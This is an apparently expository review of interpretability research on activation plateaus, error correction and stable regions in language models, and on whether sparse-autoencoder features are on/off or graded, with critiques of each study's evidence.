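If the remaining layers were linear, moving the activation twice as far would cause twice the change. If they remove small errors, the change stays near zero across an activation plateau and then rises steeply. Many plots use the KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities of the two runs differ. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts out flat in any smooth network, whether or not the network corrects errors. The distance between the two runs' late-layer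 activation vectors doesn't have this drawback. One needs a control case with either measure.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

To test the theory of computation in superposition, which requires some form of error correction to keep interference from building up, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, experimented on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They fed it ten-token passages of web text and moved the activation vector after the first layer in random directions. The model's output, measured by KL divergence, barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. As a control, they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. With these vectors, the output began to change immediately.

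One proposed explanation is that a real activation vector has on the order of a hundred active features out of perhaps 20,000, and a random movement spreads thinly over all 20,000. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random movement typically shifts the readout of any one feature by $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4%, of the movement's length. Activation vectors at this point in the model are about 56 long, so rotating one by 40° moves it by about 38 but shifts a typical readout by only 1.4. Thresholds in later layers could remove many such small shifts until the movement becomes too large.

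The control is weaker than it looks because the artificial vectors are unlike anything the model processed in training. Heimersheim and Mendel concede that their result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on such vectors. The result does show that later layers respond differently near real activation vectors than near artificial ones, but it doesn't explain why.

They also predicted that a movement concentrated on a few features should leave the plateau sooner. They moved one real activation vector towards another as a substitute for feature directions, and the output changed earlier than with random targets. This result has not held up well. A movement from $a$ towards a target $t$ has the direction $t - a$, so it subtracts the original vector as well as adding the new one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposed a better baseline, and Lee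 (2024) calls the earlier one flawed because it involved this subtraction. Heimersheim now thinks that the choice of baseline may explain most of the difference. This correction does not affect the plateaus themselves.

### Stable regions between two texts

A random movement usually leads to a vector that no text would produce. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved from one real activation vector to another. If two texts give the vectors $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, they replaced $A$ with

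$$A + t\,(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $t$ between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved, as a share of its total movement at $t = 1$.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activation vector from that of one text to that of another and measured how the output changed. One pair of texts consisted of "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", for which the model's most probable next words are "quiet" and "a" respectively. The output stayed close to that of the first text, jumped somewhere in the middle and then stayed close to that of the second. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight. They conclude that the space of activation vectors divides into stable regions, and that similar texts share a region while dissimilar ones do not. The straight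 curve shows that no sharp boundary lies between the two similar texts, but it does not quite establish that they share a region, because dividing by the total change in output hides how large that change is.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. They became steeper in the middle as training progressed, and were steeper in larger models. The architecture alone therefore does not produce stable regions. Training might steepen the average curve by creating more regions or by making existing boundaries sharper. Two-dimensional slices through activation space show boundaries becoming sharper, and a few suggest that a region split in two.

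Stable regions are much larger than the regions where a language model is approximately linear. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign between two texts, but the path between them usually crossed only one stable-region boundary.

It is less clear what the regions represent. Janiak and colleagues sorted the pairs by their steepest slope. In the pairs with the gentlest curves, both passages consistently ended in the same token, such as "the" or a comma, even if they had nothing else in common, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After one layer, the last token's activation vector may contain little more than the identity of that token, so many of the regions might correspond to tokens, which are discrete anyway, rather than meanings. When they started from the seventh layer, where the vector should contain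 more context, they still found a jump in Qwen2-1.5B, but it was smoother.

Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, found that the plateaus build up across layers, with each layer making them slightly flatter and the boundaries slightly sharper. The number of layers between the movement and the measurement therefore matters most, and even a weak effect per layer can add up to a plateau. Suppose each layer moves a point at position $x$ between two texts to $3x^2 - 2x^3$. A point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer and to 0.03 after five, while a point at 0.6 moves to 0.97 after five.

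The researchers then held parts of the model constant along the whole path. The plateaus remained almost unchanged when they fixed the output of the attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, but disappeared when they fixed the output of the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. A variant of the model without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activation vectors, had nearly the same plateaus. These results fit the theory that neurons with thresholds correct the errors, but do not confirm it, since MLP blocks would be the likely source under most other explanations too.

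### Artificial activation vectors

If plateaus arise because later layers remove interference between features, any sparse combination of features should have one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this by building activation vectors from the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Two recipes build artificial vectors from the entries that were active for a real text. The simple recipe replaces each entry with another that is active about equally often, and gives the replacement the original entry's value. The more careful recipe also preserves the angles between the strongest entry and the others. The resulting vectors have about the right number of active features, at the right strengths, but do not come from any text.

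One experiment moved real activation vectors towards various targets in up to 100 equal steps and recorded where the output changed fastest. The average was step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones. For artificial targets, it was step 50 for simple vectors and step 43 for carefully constructed ones, close to the result for real targets.

Another experiment started from the artificial vectors and moved in random directions. Real activation vectors had the flattest surroundings and the simple artificial vectors had the steepest, while vectors made with the careful recipe fell in between. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained very little of the difference between real and artificial vectors.

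One interpretation is that the dictionary entries are not the features the model computes with, so the artificial vectors are not sparse combinations of features. A second is that the entries are features, but later layers correct errors only around combinations that occur in practice. A random selection might combine French, Japanese and Python code in one token, and training does not optimise the model for such combinations. The second interpretation would count against the simple version of the theory, in which each feature has its own threshold regardless of which other features are present.

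### A test with pairs of directions

A plateau shows that something suppresses small movements, but the theory predicts more specifically that the network suppresses interference while letting real feature signals through. A movement along a feature direction should therefore have more effect than an equally long movement along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call this feature-specific error correction.

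The problem with the 2024 baseline showed that simply comparing feature directions with random ones is unreliable. The model also reacts more strongly to some directions than to others, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared directions with mixtures of the same directions. If "wealth" and "gender" are features, the model should react more to either one than to a blend of the two, after adjusting for how strongly it reacts to each.

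They took two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, made them perpendicular to each other and to the activation vector, and formed

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi \; d_1 + \sin\varphi \; d_2,$$

where $\varphi = 0°$ gives the first direction, $90°$ the second and $45°$ an equal mixture. For each $\varphi$, they rotated the activation vector towards $d(\varphi)$ after an early layer until the activation vector at the second-to-last layer had changed by a set amount. The rotation needed for this is the plateau-breaking angle. They set the required change separately for each pair, at half the largest response that both directions could reach on their own, and took the median over 30 short web texts.

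Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions. The researchers fitted the angles for all mixtures with the equation

$$\frac{1}{\sin^p \alpha(\varphi)} = \frac{\cos^p \varphi}{\sin^p \alpha_1} + \frac{\sin^p \varphi}{\sin^p \alpha_2}.$$

When the vector moves along two directions at once, one can plot how far it moves along each before the plateau breaks, as a fraction of the distance needed along that direction alone. The points form a superellipse with exponent $p$, which is a circle at $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. A square would mean that each direction has its own threshold and that the response jumps when movement along either direction crosses its threshold.

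Suppose that both pure directions break the plateau at 20°. For an equal mixture, the equation gives

$$\sin\alpha(45°) = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin 20°.$$

With $p = 2$, the mixture also breaks the plateau at 20°. The angle rises to 21.3° with $p = 2.42$ and 28.9° with infinite $p$.

### Why an exponent of 2 privileges no direction

The equation comes from a simple model of the response. A movement $v$ has the effect

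$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are the privileged directions, the weights $w_i$ determine how sensitive the model is to each, and $F$ is some function of the total. For two perpendicular directions with equal weights and a movement of length 1, the sum is $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$ for every mixture if $p = 2$. The response is the same whether the movement follows one direction or any blend. With $p = 4$, the sum is 1 for the pure directions and only 1/2 for an equal mixture.

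Unequal weights do not solve the problem. If $p = 2$ and the weights are 4 and 1, an equal mixture of the two directions has a sum of 2.5, while the second direction alone has a sum of 1. The mixture is more effective than the second direction, even though the second direction is supposed to be a feature and the mixture is not.

When features outnumber dimensions, a sum with $p = 2$ also cannot make every feature direction stand out from its surroundings. This is because the sum equals $v^\top A v$, where $A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$, and $A$ has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the layer has dimensions, however many features it includes. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

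### The measured exponents

The candidate feature directions came from three methods. The first produces contrastive directions, which are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 of these, covering 14 concepts (such as gender, wealth and tense), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions that barely overlapped. They also took the 33 most active entries from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The third method, MELBO, searches for directions with the largest possible effect on later layers.

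The controls were random directions, directions of greatest variance (PCA) and averaged differences between randomly paired texts. The last control is the strictest because its directions differ from the contrastive ones only in that the paired texts share no concept.

The table shows their results for Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The last column, calculated from the formula for equal mixtures, shows how much further an activation has to move along a mixture than along a pure direction.

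| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra movement for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE entries | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | under 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | under 1% |

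The contrastive result is the strongest, and it also appeared in five other models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen3-1.7B). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the measure of change, the threshold, the source of the texts and the way of moving the vector, and the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

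The other two results are less secure. The interval for MELBO nearly includes 2, and a method that selects directions for their large effect may favour directions that have a larger effect than their own mixtures. The researchers tested SAE entries in only one model. In preliminary experiments published in March 2026, movements along SAE directions had to be about as large as random ones to break the plateau in most cases, whereas much smaller movements along contrastive directions broke it. The two SAE findings are compatible, because the exponent compares directions with their mixtures, not with random directions, but together they are weaker evidence than the exponent alone would be.

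The effect is consistent but small. Even for contrastive directions, the model's response is much closer to the circle, where no direction is special, than to the square, where each direction has a separate threshold. If the thresholds were separate, an equal mixture of two directions would need 41% more movement than either direction alone, but it needs only about 6% more.

Inaccurate directions might explain part of this shortfall. To check the method, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to toy networks that remove noise from their input and whose features are known. Each network has 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features, two of which are active on each input. Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In one of these networks, the plateau ended after a movement of 4.1 to 4.3 along a single feature, 4.7 along an equal mixture of features and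 5.9 along a random direction. When the researchers used directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the true ones, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, the same range as in language models.

The true exponent may therefore be larger than the measured 2.42. But 2.42 could equally be an accurate measurement of a weak preference, and we cannot tell which without knowing a language model's true features. The toy network was also designed with on/off features and an unusual activation function. Its results show that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not that a high exponent always indicates error correction.

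### Objections

The most basic objection appeared in a comment under the 2024 report. A reader called Lawrence argued that two ordinary facts would produce the same results without superposition. First, if a model behaves correctly, its output should not change much when the input varies slightly, and slightly different inputs have slightly different activation vectors. We should therefore expect plateaus around real activation vectors, but have no particular reason to expect them elsewhere. Second, if the model reads its features along certain directions, movements along those directions will have more effect than random ones, which are nearly perpendicular to all of them.

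Heimersheim accepted that his results could not distinguish superposition from its absence. But he replied that correct behaviour explains why a model should be insensitive and leaves the mechanism unexplained. When he moved the vector at the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random directions disappeared. This suggests that the difference arises in the layers in between, rather than because the movement survives every layer and vanishes only in the final conversion to probabilities. He concluded that some kind of error correction must occur, although many mechanisms with thresholds could provide it.

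Both sides seem right about different questions. Plateaus are good evidence that trained models shrink small disturbances, but poor evidence that they do so because features interfere with each other.

The measured exponents are only a partial answer to the objection. Correct behaviour alone does not explain why mixing two contrastive directions reduces their effect when mixing random differences does not. But a network without superposition could produce the same pattern. If it had one neuron for wealth and another for gender, each with its own threshold, the exponent would be well above 2. Superposition requires more privileged directions than dimensions, and the experiments tested a few dozen directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which is too few to show superposition.

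Another objection is that stable regions may reflect discrete outputs. A language model has to choose between separate words, so an activation vector halfway between "quiet" and "a" has no useful meaning, and training would plausibly push such vectors to one side or the other. In the experiments of Janiak and colleagues, the gap between the model's scores for the two predicted words did follow the same curve as the activation vector. The plateaus in GPT-2 Large were forming many layers before the output, but those layers might already be preparing the choice of a word, so this doesn't settle the matter. A network with continuous outputs, such as one that produces 3D shapes, would be a better test.

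Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise a third possibility, that real activation vectors lie on or near a curved surface within the larger space and later layers push a displaced vector back towards that surface. This would correct errors without fixed feature directions or individual thresholds. It would also fit the weaker plateaus around artificial vectors, since a vector built from a dictionary of features can easily lie off the surface.

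Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that an exponent above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They had searched for directions with the highest exponent, hoping to find features without labelled examples, but in these preliminary experiments the search returned directions that did not otherwise behave like features. This also weakens the result for known concepts, since something other than being a feature can evidently raise the exponent.

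### Layers that undo each other's work

A different kind of correction occurs even when nobody disturbs the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point against that of the layer directly before it. If layers only built on earlier layers' output, these vectors would be unrelated or point in similar directions.

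The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in places. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two independent random vectors would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.03. If two contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier layer added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and began to appear about a fifth of the way through, so the model learns it.

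Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and that the next layer removes those that do not fit. For example, one layer might add both the financial and the geographical sense of "bank", and the next might remove the wrong one. The effect was more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, which is consistent with this explanation because their role depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurred in an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

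This mechanism is probably not the source of the plateaus. GPT-2 and the Phi models have clear plateaus but do not show the opposition between layers. Gemma shows the opposition, but it was the only model in which Janiak and colleagues did not find stable regions, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did measure plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

The two also differ mathematically. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed approximately in proportion. A proportional correction that removes a fifth of a small error also removes a fifth of a large signal in the same direction, so it cannot remove interference while preserving features. By itself, it produces a straight curve with no plateau. The finding is still a reason for caution when reading features from a single layer, because the next layer may remove some of what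 that layer has written.

Both mechanisms could explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature far beyond its normal strength to change a model's behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues attribute this to the next layer removing part of what was added. A plateau would have the same effect, because a small addition would not move the activation past the plateau's boundary.

### Plateaus and on/off values

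Both on/off and graded features can produce a plateau. Suppose that later layers apply the filter that removes readouts below 0.2 and keeps those above 0.4. A random movement that shifts each readout by up to 0.1 then has no effect on absent features, which make up 99.5% of the total if 100 of 20,000 are active. A feature with the value 0.8 might be passed on as 0.7 or 0.9, so its value remains graded. The output changes only a little because the filter removes most of the shifts.

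The two cases differ in how flat the plateau is. If later layers also rounded active features to a fixed value, small movements would not change the output. The measured plateaus are not completely flat. Giglemiani and colleagues describe them as the linear part at the start of the curve, where the output already changes slowly. This slope could come from graded values or from imperfect rounding.

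The paths between two texts give stronger evidence against graded values. At $t = 0.3$, every feature that occurs only in the first text has lost 30% of its value, yet the output often hardly differs from that of the undisturbed text, which looks like rounding. Layer normalisation may partly explain this, because it rescales the shortened vector and restores some of the lost strength. The two texts also usually end in different tokens, and only one token can occupy a position. A model could sharply separate such mutually exclusive alternatives and still represent other properties, such as how positive a review is, by degree.

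The exponent $p$ does not help distinguish on/off features from graded ones. It rises if each feature has its own threshold, and a threshold that removes weak signals raises it whether or not strong signals are graded. The absence of plateaus would not rule out on/off features either, because later layers might read them linearly.

A more direct test would be to change the strength of an already active feature along its own direction. If features are on/off, there should be another plateau around the normal value, where moderate increases and decreases don't affect the output, whereas if they are graded, the output should change steadily with the feature's strength.

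## Whether recovered features are on or off

If a feature is either on or off, the non-zero values that a sparse autoencoder recovers for it should cluster around one number well away from zero, and replacing them all with that number should make little difference. Later layers might also barely respond at first when a researcher gradually removes the feature, then respond all at once. This sudden response is weaker evidence because it describes the behaviour of later layers rather than the feature's values.

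The cost of rounding is easy to calculate. Suppose that a feature's non-zero values have mean $\bar v$ and variance $s^2$. Replacing each of them with $\bar v$ causes an average squared error of $s^2$ on the inputs where the feature is active, so the share of its mean square that goes missing is

$$\frac{s^2}{\bar v^2 + s^2}.$$

This is 0% for a true on/off feature. It is 25% if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and 50% if they follow an exponential distribution, in which weak values are common and strong ones rare.

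### Position in a model of 3D shapes

The plateaus in language models may simply reflect the choice between separate words. Position in space is continuous, so models of 3D shapes are an interesting alternative. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. The network picks 4,096 points from an object and computes a vector of 64 numbers for each. A decoder uses these vectors to determine which parts of space the object occupies.

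Miao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from 53,000 objects. Its dictionary had 512 entries, about 8 of which were active per vector. The researchers then coloured each object's points by the value of one feature at a time. Most features encoded position and lit up in stripes along a single axis. Others responded to edges or to smooth surfaces facing a particular direction, and some had no recognisable meaning.

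The autoencoder found many features that are each active in one region, or in several separate ones. In principle, three features could encode position, one for each axis, with values that vary continuously along it. Feature 313, for example, was active mainly at the positive end of the z-axis. When the researchers gradually removed it, the parts of the shape that depended on it disappeared there and emerged elsewhere, without sliding across the space in between. When they replaced feature 363 with an equal amount of feature 426, which marks a different region of the y-axis, a cobblestone path moved upwards and kept its form. These interventions are good evidence that the decoder uses the features, or at least their directions, to place parts of an object.

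To test for discreteness more systematically, Miao and colleagues removed 16 features from each object, one at a time, which makes 848,000 ablations. Let $\hat f_j$ be the value of feature $j$ at a point and $d_j$ its direction. They replaced the vector $h$ at each point with

$$h' = h - t\,\hat f_j\, d_j,$$

and increased $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they measured the mean squared error of the reconstructed object. The typical curve was S-shaped: the error hardly changed at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. (They subtracted the feature from the original vector, so the autoencoder's own reconstruction error did not affect the result.)

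The shape of the error curve varied with the total rise in error, called the feature's impact. In high-impact ablations, the error was between its initial and final levels for a smaller range of $t$, and the steepest part of the curve stood out more clearly. The transition point, the value of $t$ at which half of the rise had occurred, was usually near 0.5. In low-impact ablations, the transition points pooled across all features formed two clusters, one on either side of the middle, but each individual feature had only one cluster, away from the centre.

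### A smooth change that looks like a step

S-shaped curves show that the reconstructed object responds in steps, but they don't establish that the feature values are on or off, because a decoder can turn a smooth change into a step. Dora-VAE's decoder predicts whether the object occupies each location, which is close to a yes/no question even though space is continuous.

Suppose that the decoder's answer for one location is

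$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where a high score $u$ means that the location is occupied. Suppose further that $u$ falls in a straight line as a feature disappears, so that nothing about the feature or its effect on the score is discrete. The table shows the squared change in the answer, as a percentage of its final size.

| Share of the feature removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
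| Score falls from 4 to −4 | 0% | 1% | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Score falls from 1 to −1 | 0% | 6% | 25% | 59% | 100% |

The feature that moves the score from 4 to −4 has the higher impact (0.93 against 0.21) and the clearer S-shape. The other row is close to 6%, 25% and 56%, the values a squared straight line would give. So a graded feature and an ordinary yes/no output are enough to make high-impact ablations look more discrete than low-impact ones.

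The same example can produce off-centre transition points. Half of the final error is present at $t = 0.82$ if the score falls from 4 to −1, and at $t = 0.45$ if it falls from 1 to −4. Both features have an impact of 0.51, well below that of the feature that moves the score from 4 to −4, whose transition point is 0.61. Whether Dora-VAE's decoder behaves like this is unknown, but features can split into high and low impact without being on/off.

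The network's training may also have flattened the start of the curves. Dora-VAE adds random noise to each vector before decoding it, so the decoder has to tolerate small changes of any kind.

Miao and colleagues considered a different artefact, in which the autoencoder misestimates feature values in a way that happens to correlate with impact. They tested how well three quantities predicted a feature's transition point. The logarithm of impact explained about 18% of the variation on average, the feature's average value explained 4% to 6%, and the share of points at which the feature was active explained about 2%. This makes an autoencoder error a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the decoder, because impact is a property of the decoder's output.

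### The proposed explanation

Miao and colleagues also offer an account of why a network would learn discrete features. A feature contributes $f_j w_j$ to the activation vector. If $\theta$ is one of the network's parameters, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial (f_j w_j)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \theta}\, w_j + f_j\, \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial \theta}.$$

The second term, which changes the feature's direction, is proportional to the feature's value, so inputs on which the feature is strong influence its direction most. The researchers suspect that a feature that starts as a sliding coordinate gradually comes to represent only the positions where it is strongest.

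A similar argument is meant to explain where the transition points fall. The error changes fastest near a transition, so training would push feature values away from it on both sides, leaving the transition in the middle. Miao and colleagues suggest that the network shifts interference from important features onto low-impact ones, and that this moves the low-impact features' transition points off centre.

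This account remains speculative. The experiments examined a network that had already finished training, so they could not show features becoming discrete, and the researchers propose testing the idea in toy models. The first step also seems too weak to support its conclusion, because large input values also have the most influence over the slope in ordinary linear regression, and the result is still a straight line.

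### How a dictionary can make a continuous quantity look discrete

The autoencoder may have created the separate regions. Consider again an elephant that can turn by any angle $\theta$, and suppose a layer represents its orientation as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Suppose also that the autoencoder's dictionary has eight directions, 45° apart, and that it keeps only the largest entry. Each entry is then active over a 45° range of orientations. While active, its value is the cosine of the angle between the elephant's orientation and the entry's direction, which lies between 0.92 and 1.

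By the formula for rounding, replacing these values with a constant would lose only about 0.05% of the mean square. The values would look like eight almost perfect on/off features, even though the orientation is continuous. The reconstruction would look good too, because the single active entry captures 95% of the vector's squared length.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes the general problem that when a network represents something along a curve, each feature of a sparse autoencoder captures only part of that curve.

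Position in Dora-VAE is a likely case. The network receives each point's coordinates as a positional encoding, which usually consists of sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. As a point moves along an axis, its encoding traces a curve, and thresholding one of the waves produces stripes. Miao and colleagues compare the features to a positional encoding.

They also found that the division into regions was not very reproducible. They trained ten autoencoders on different subsets of the data and matched their dictionary entries as well as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched entries was about 0.42 with 256 entries, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect that many ways of dividing up space work about equally well. If the network itself divided space into fixed regions, we would expect different autoencoders to agree more closely.

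The rule that keeps only the largest entries can also create on/off values by itself. Suppose an encoder's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule removes everything below 0.7. The remaining values lie between 0.7 and 1, well away from zero. Replacing them with their mean would lose 1% of their mean square, compared with 25% for the original outputs. Miao and colleagues selected the largest values across batches of 327,680 vectors, which is nearly the same as applying a constant threshold.

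If the rule instead keeps a fixed number of entries per vector, an entry can jump to zero even when its own feature hasn't changed. With $k = 2$ and an encoder output of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0), the 0.4 is kept, but it becomes zero if the second entry rises to 0.5. A histogram of feature values is therefore informative only if it includes the encoder's outputs before this selection.

### Networks retrained with on/off codes

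A more direct approach is to force features to be on or off and measure how much worse the network performs. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) did this inside the network in *Codebook Features*. They replaced an activation vector with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors from a learned list, called a codebook. Each vector in the codebook, called a code, is either added at full strength or left out. They inserted codebooks into pretrained language models and continued training the whole network so that it could adapt to the restriction.

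The table gives the share of next tokens that the models predicted correctly. The small model has one layer, and the large one has 24 layers and 410 million parameters.

| Codebooks | Small model, children's stories | Large model, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| Attention, $k = 8$ | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Attention, $k = 64$ | – | 48.4% |
| MLP, $k = 100$ | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| MLP, 16 groups with $k = 64$ | – | 48.5% |

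Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest. An unrestricted model with 160 million parameters reached 46.8% on the Wikipedia articles, so using eight codes per attention head reduced the large model's performance about as much as having three fifths fewer parameters would.

The codes were much easier to interpret than neurons. In an artificial task, a small network had to track a system with 100 states, each written as two digits. Its MLP layers had only 128 neurons, yet the codes distinguished the states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. Codes for single states identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the code for one state with the code for another, the network's predictions changed accordingly.

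However, this does not show that ordinary networks have on/off features. The networks had to learn to work with codes, and when Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the codebooks, it performed significantly worse. This suggests that the original activations did not fit an on/off code very well. Larger values of $k$ also weaken the restriction, because a network with 100 active codes can represent a graded quantity by how many similar codes it turns on.

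A sparse bottleneck can also work with graded values. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which each MLP block receives only a sparse sum of fixed directions, with coefficients that vary in size and sign. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as an unrestricted model to reach about the same loss. Positive and negative values of the same coefficient usually stood for unrelated concepts, so Mack and colleagues counted them as two features, each of which could vary in size.

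### Binary dictionaries for an unchanged model

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, left the language model unchanged and made only the dictionary's activations discrete. They kept the $k$ largest activations, as usual, and set each to 1. They did this with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector.

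The binary autoencoders explained less of the variation in the activations than graded ones did, and inserting them into the model increased its prediction error more. If the model's features were on or off, restricting the autoencoders to 0 or 1 should barely have affected these results. Part of the difference may come from the training method. Rounding to 0 or 1 gives no useful gradient, so Quirke and colleagues had to train as if the step were a smooth curve. With a standard optimiser, nearly all entries of the binary autoencoders fell out of use, and the researchers had to switch to another.

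A language model tested interpretability by writing an explanation for each feature and then using it to predict where the feature would be active. In a model with 135 million parameters, the binary features scored at least as well as the graded ones when each feature counted equally. When features were weighted by how often they were active, the binary ones often scored lower. Some binary features had no recognisable meaning and were active very frequently, one on more than half of all tokens. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

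Quirke and colleagues suggest that information previously contained in weak activations moved into these very frequent features. They cannot recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes, and suspect that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate.

The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because nobody has traced the information from weak activations to the frequent features. A simpler possibility is that a binary dictionary represents a graded feature with several entries, each for a different level. An entry meaning "at least slightly present" would be active more often than one meaning "strongly present", and would be harder to describe.

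Binary transcoders also scored higher for a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, even when frequent features counted more. They scored 0.80 against 0.66 for predicting whether a feature was active on a highlighted token. These results come from a single training run. In a separate test, simple classifiers used a few features to detect labelled concepts, and the smaller model's binary transcoders scored higher in three of four layers.

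Interpretability scores are weak evidence of whether the model uses on/off values. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The higher reconstruction error is better evidence, and it counts against purely on/off features.

### How many bits a value needs

Between on/off and fully continuous values lie codes with a limited number of levels. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to transmit activation vectors and ask how many bits it takes. If $K$ of $D$ dictionary entries are active and each value has $B$ bits of precision, the description length per token is at most about

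$$K\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The $\log_2 D$ bits specify which entry is active, and the $B$ bits specify how strongly.

One estimate for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 entries active, uses 7 bits per value and comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the original 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but the autoencoder's reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance. On/off values would reduce the autoencoder's total to about 950 bits, because they need no bits for strength. An on/off code could therefore use 96 active entries for the same 1,405 bits. Comparing binary and graded dictionaries at equal $k$ (the number of active entries), as Quirke and colleagues did, lets the graded ones use more bits.

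Ayonrinde and colleagues also rounded the values of autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Rounding to roughly 5 bits (about 32 levels) per non-zero value changed the mean squared error by only 0.0001, compared with a target of 0.0150.

Continuous values would pass this test just as easily, so the small loss is not evidence that feature values are discrete. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to $2^B$ levels loses $\tfrac14 \cdot 4^{-B}$ of their mean square. That is 25% with one level, 6% with two and 0.02% with 32. Only rounding to one or two levels could separate on/off features from graded ones. The experiment does show that the last few decimal places of a feature value carry little information.

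Description length can also favour more continuous structure. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups dictionary directions into small blocks, so a feature can vary in several dimensions at once. For activations from the image model DINOv3, these blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at the same distortion, for every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. This would be expected if many visual features resemble the turning elephant, whose orientation takes two graded numbers to describe but many on/off entries to approximate. However, the comparison did not include binary dictionaries.

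### Weak and strong activations

The most convincing evidence that features are graded would be activations whose size tracks some degree in the input, such as how positive a review is. Much of the evidence from language models instead shows that weak activations are less specific than strong ones. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature for Arabic script responded almost exclusively to Arabic when strongly active, but weak activations also occurred on other text.

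Quirke and colleagues describe a similar feature in a graded transcoder. They sorted its activations by strength into ten equal groups. In the top seven, the feature was active inside explanatory comments in Python programs. In the lower groups, it also responded to a wide range of text unrelated to code.

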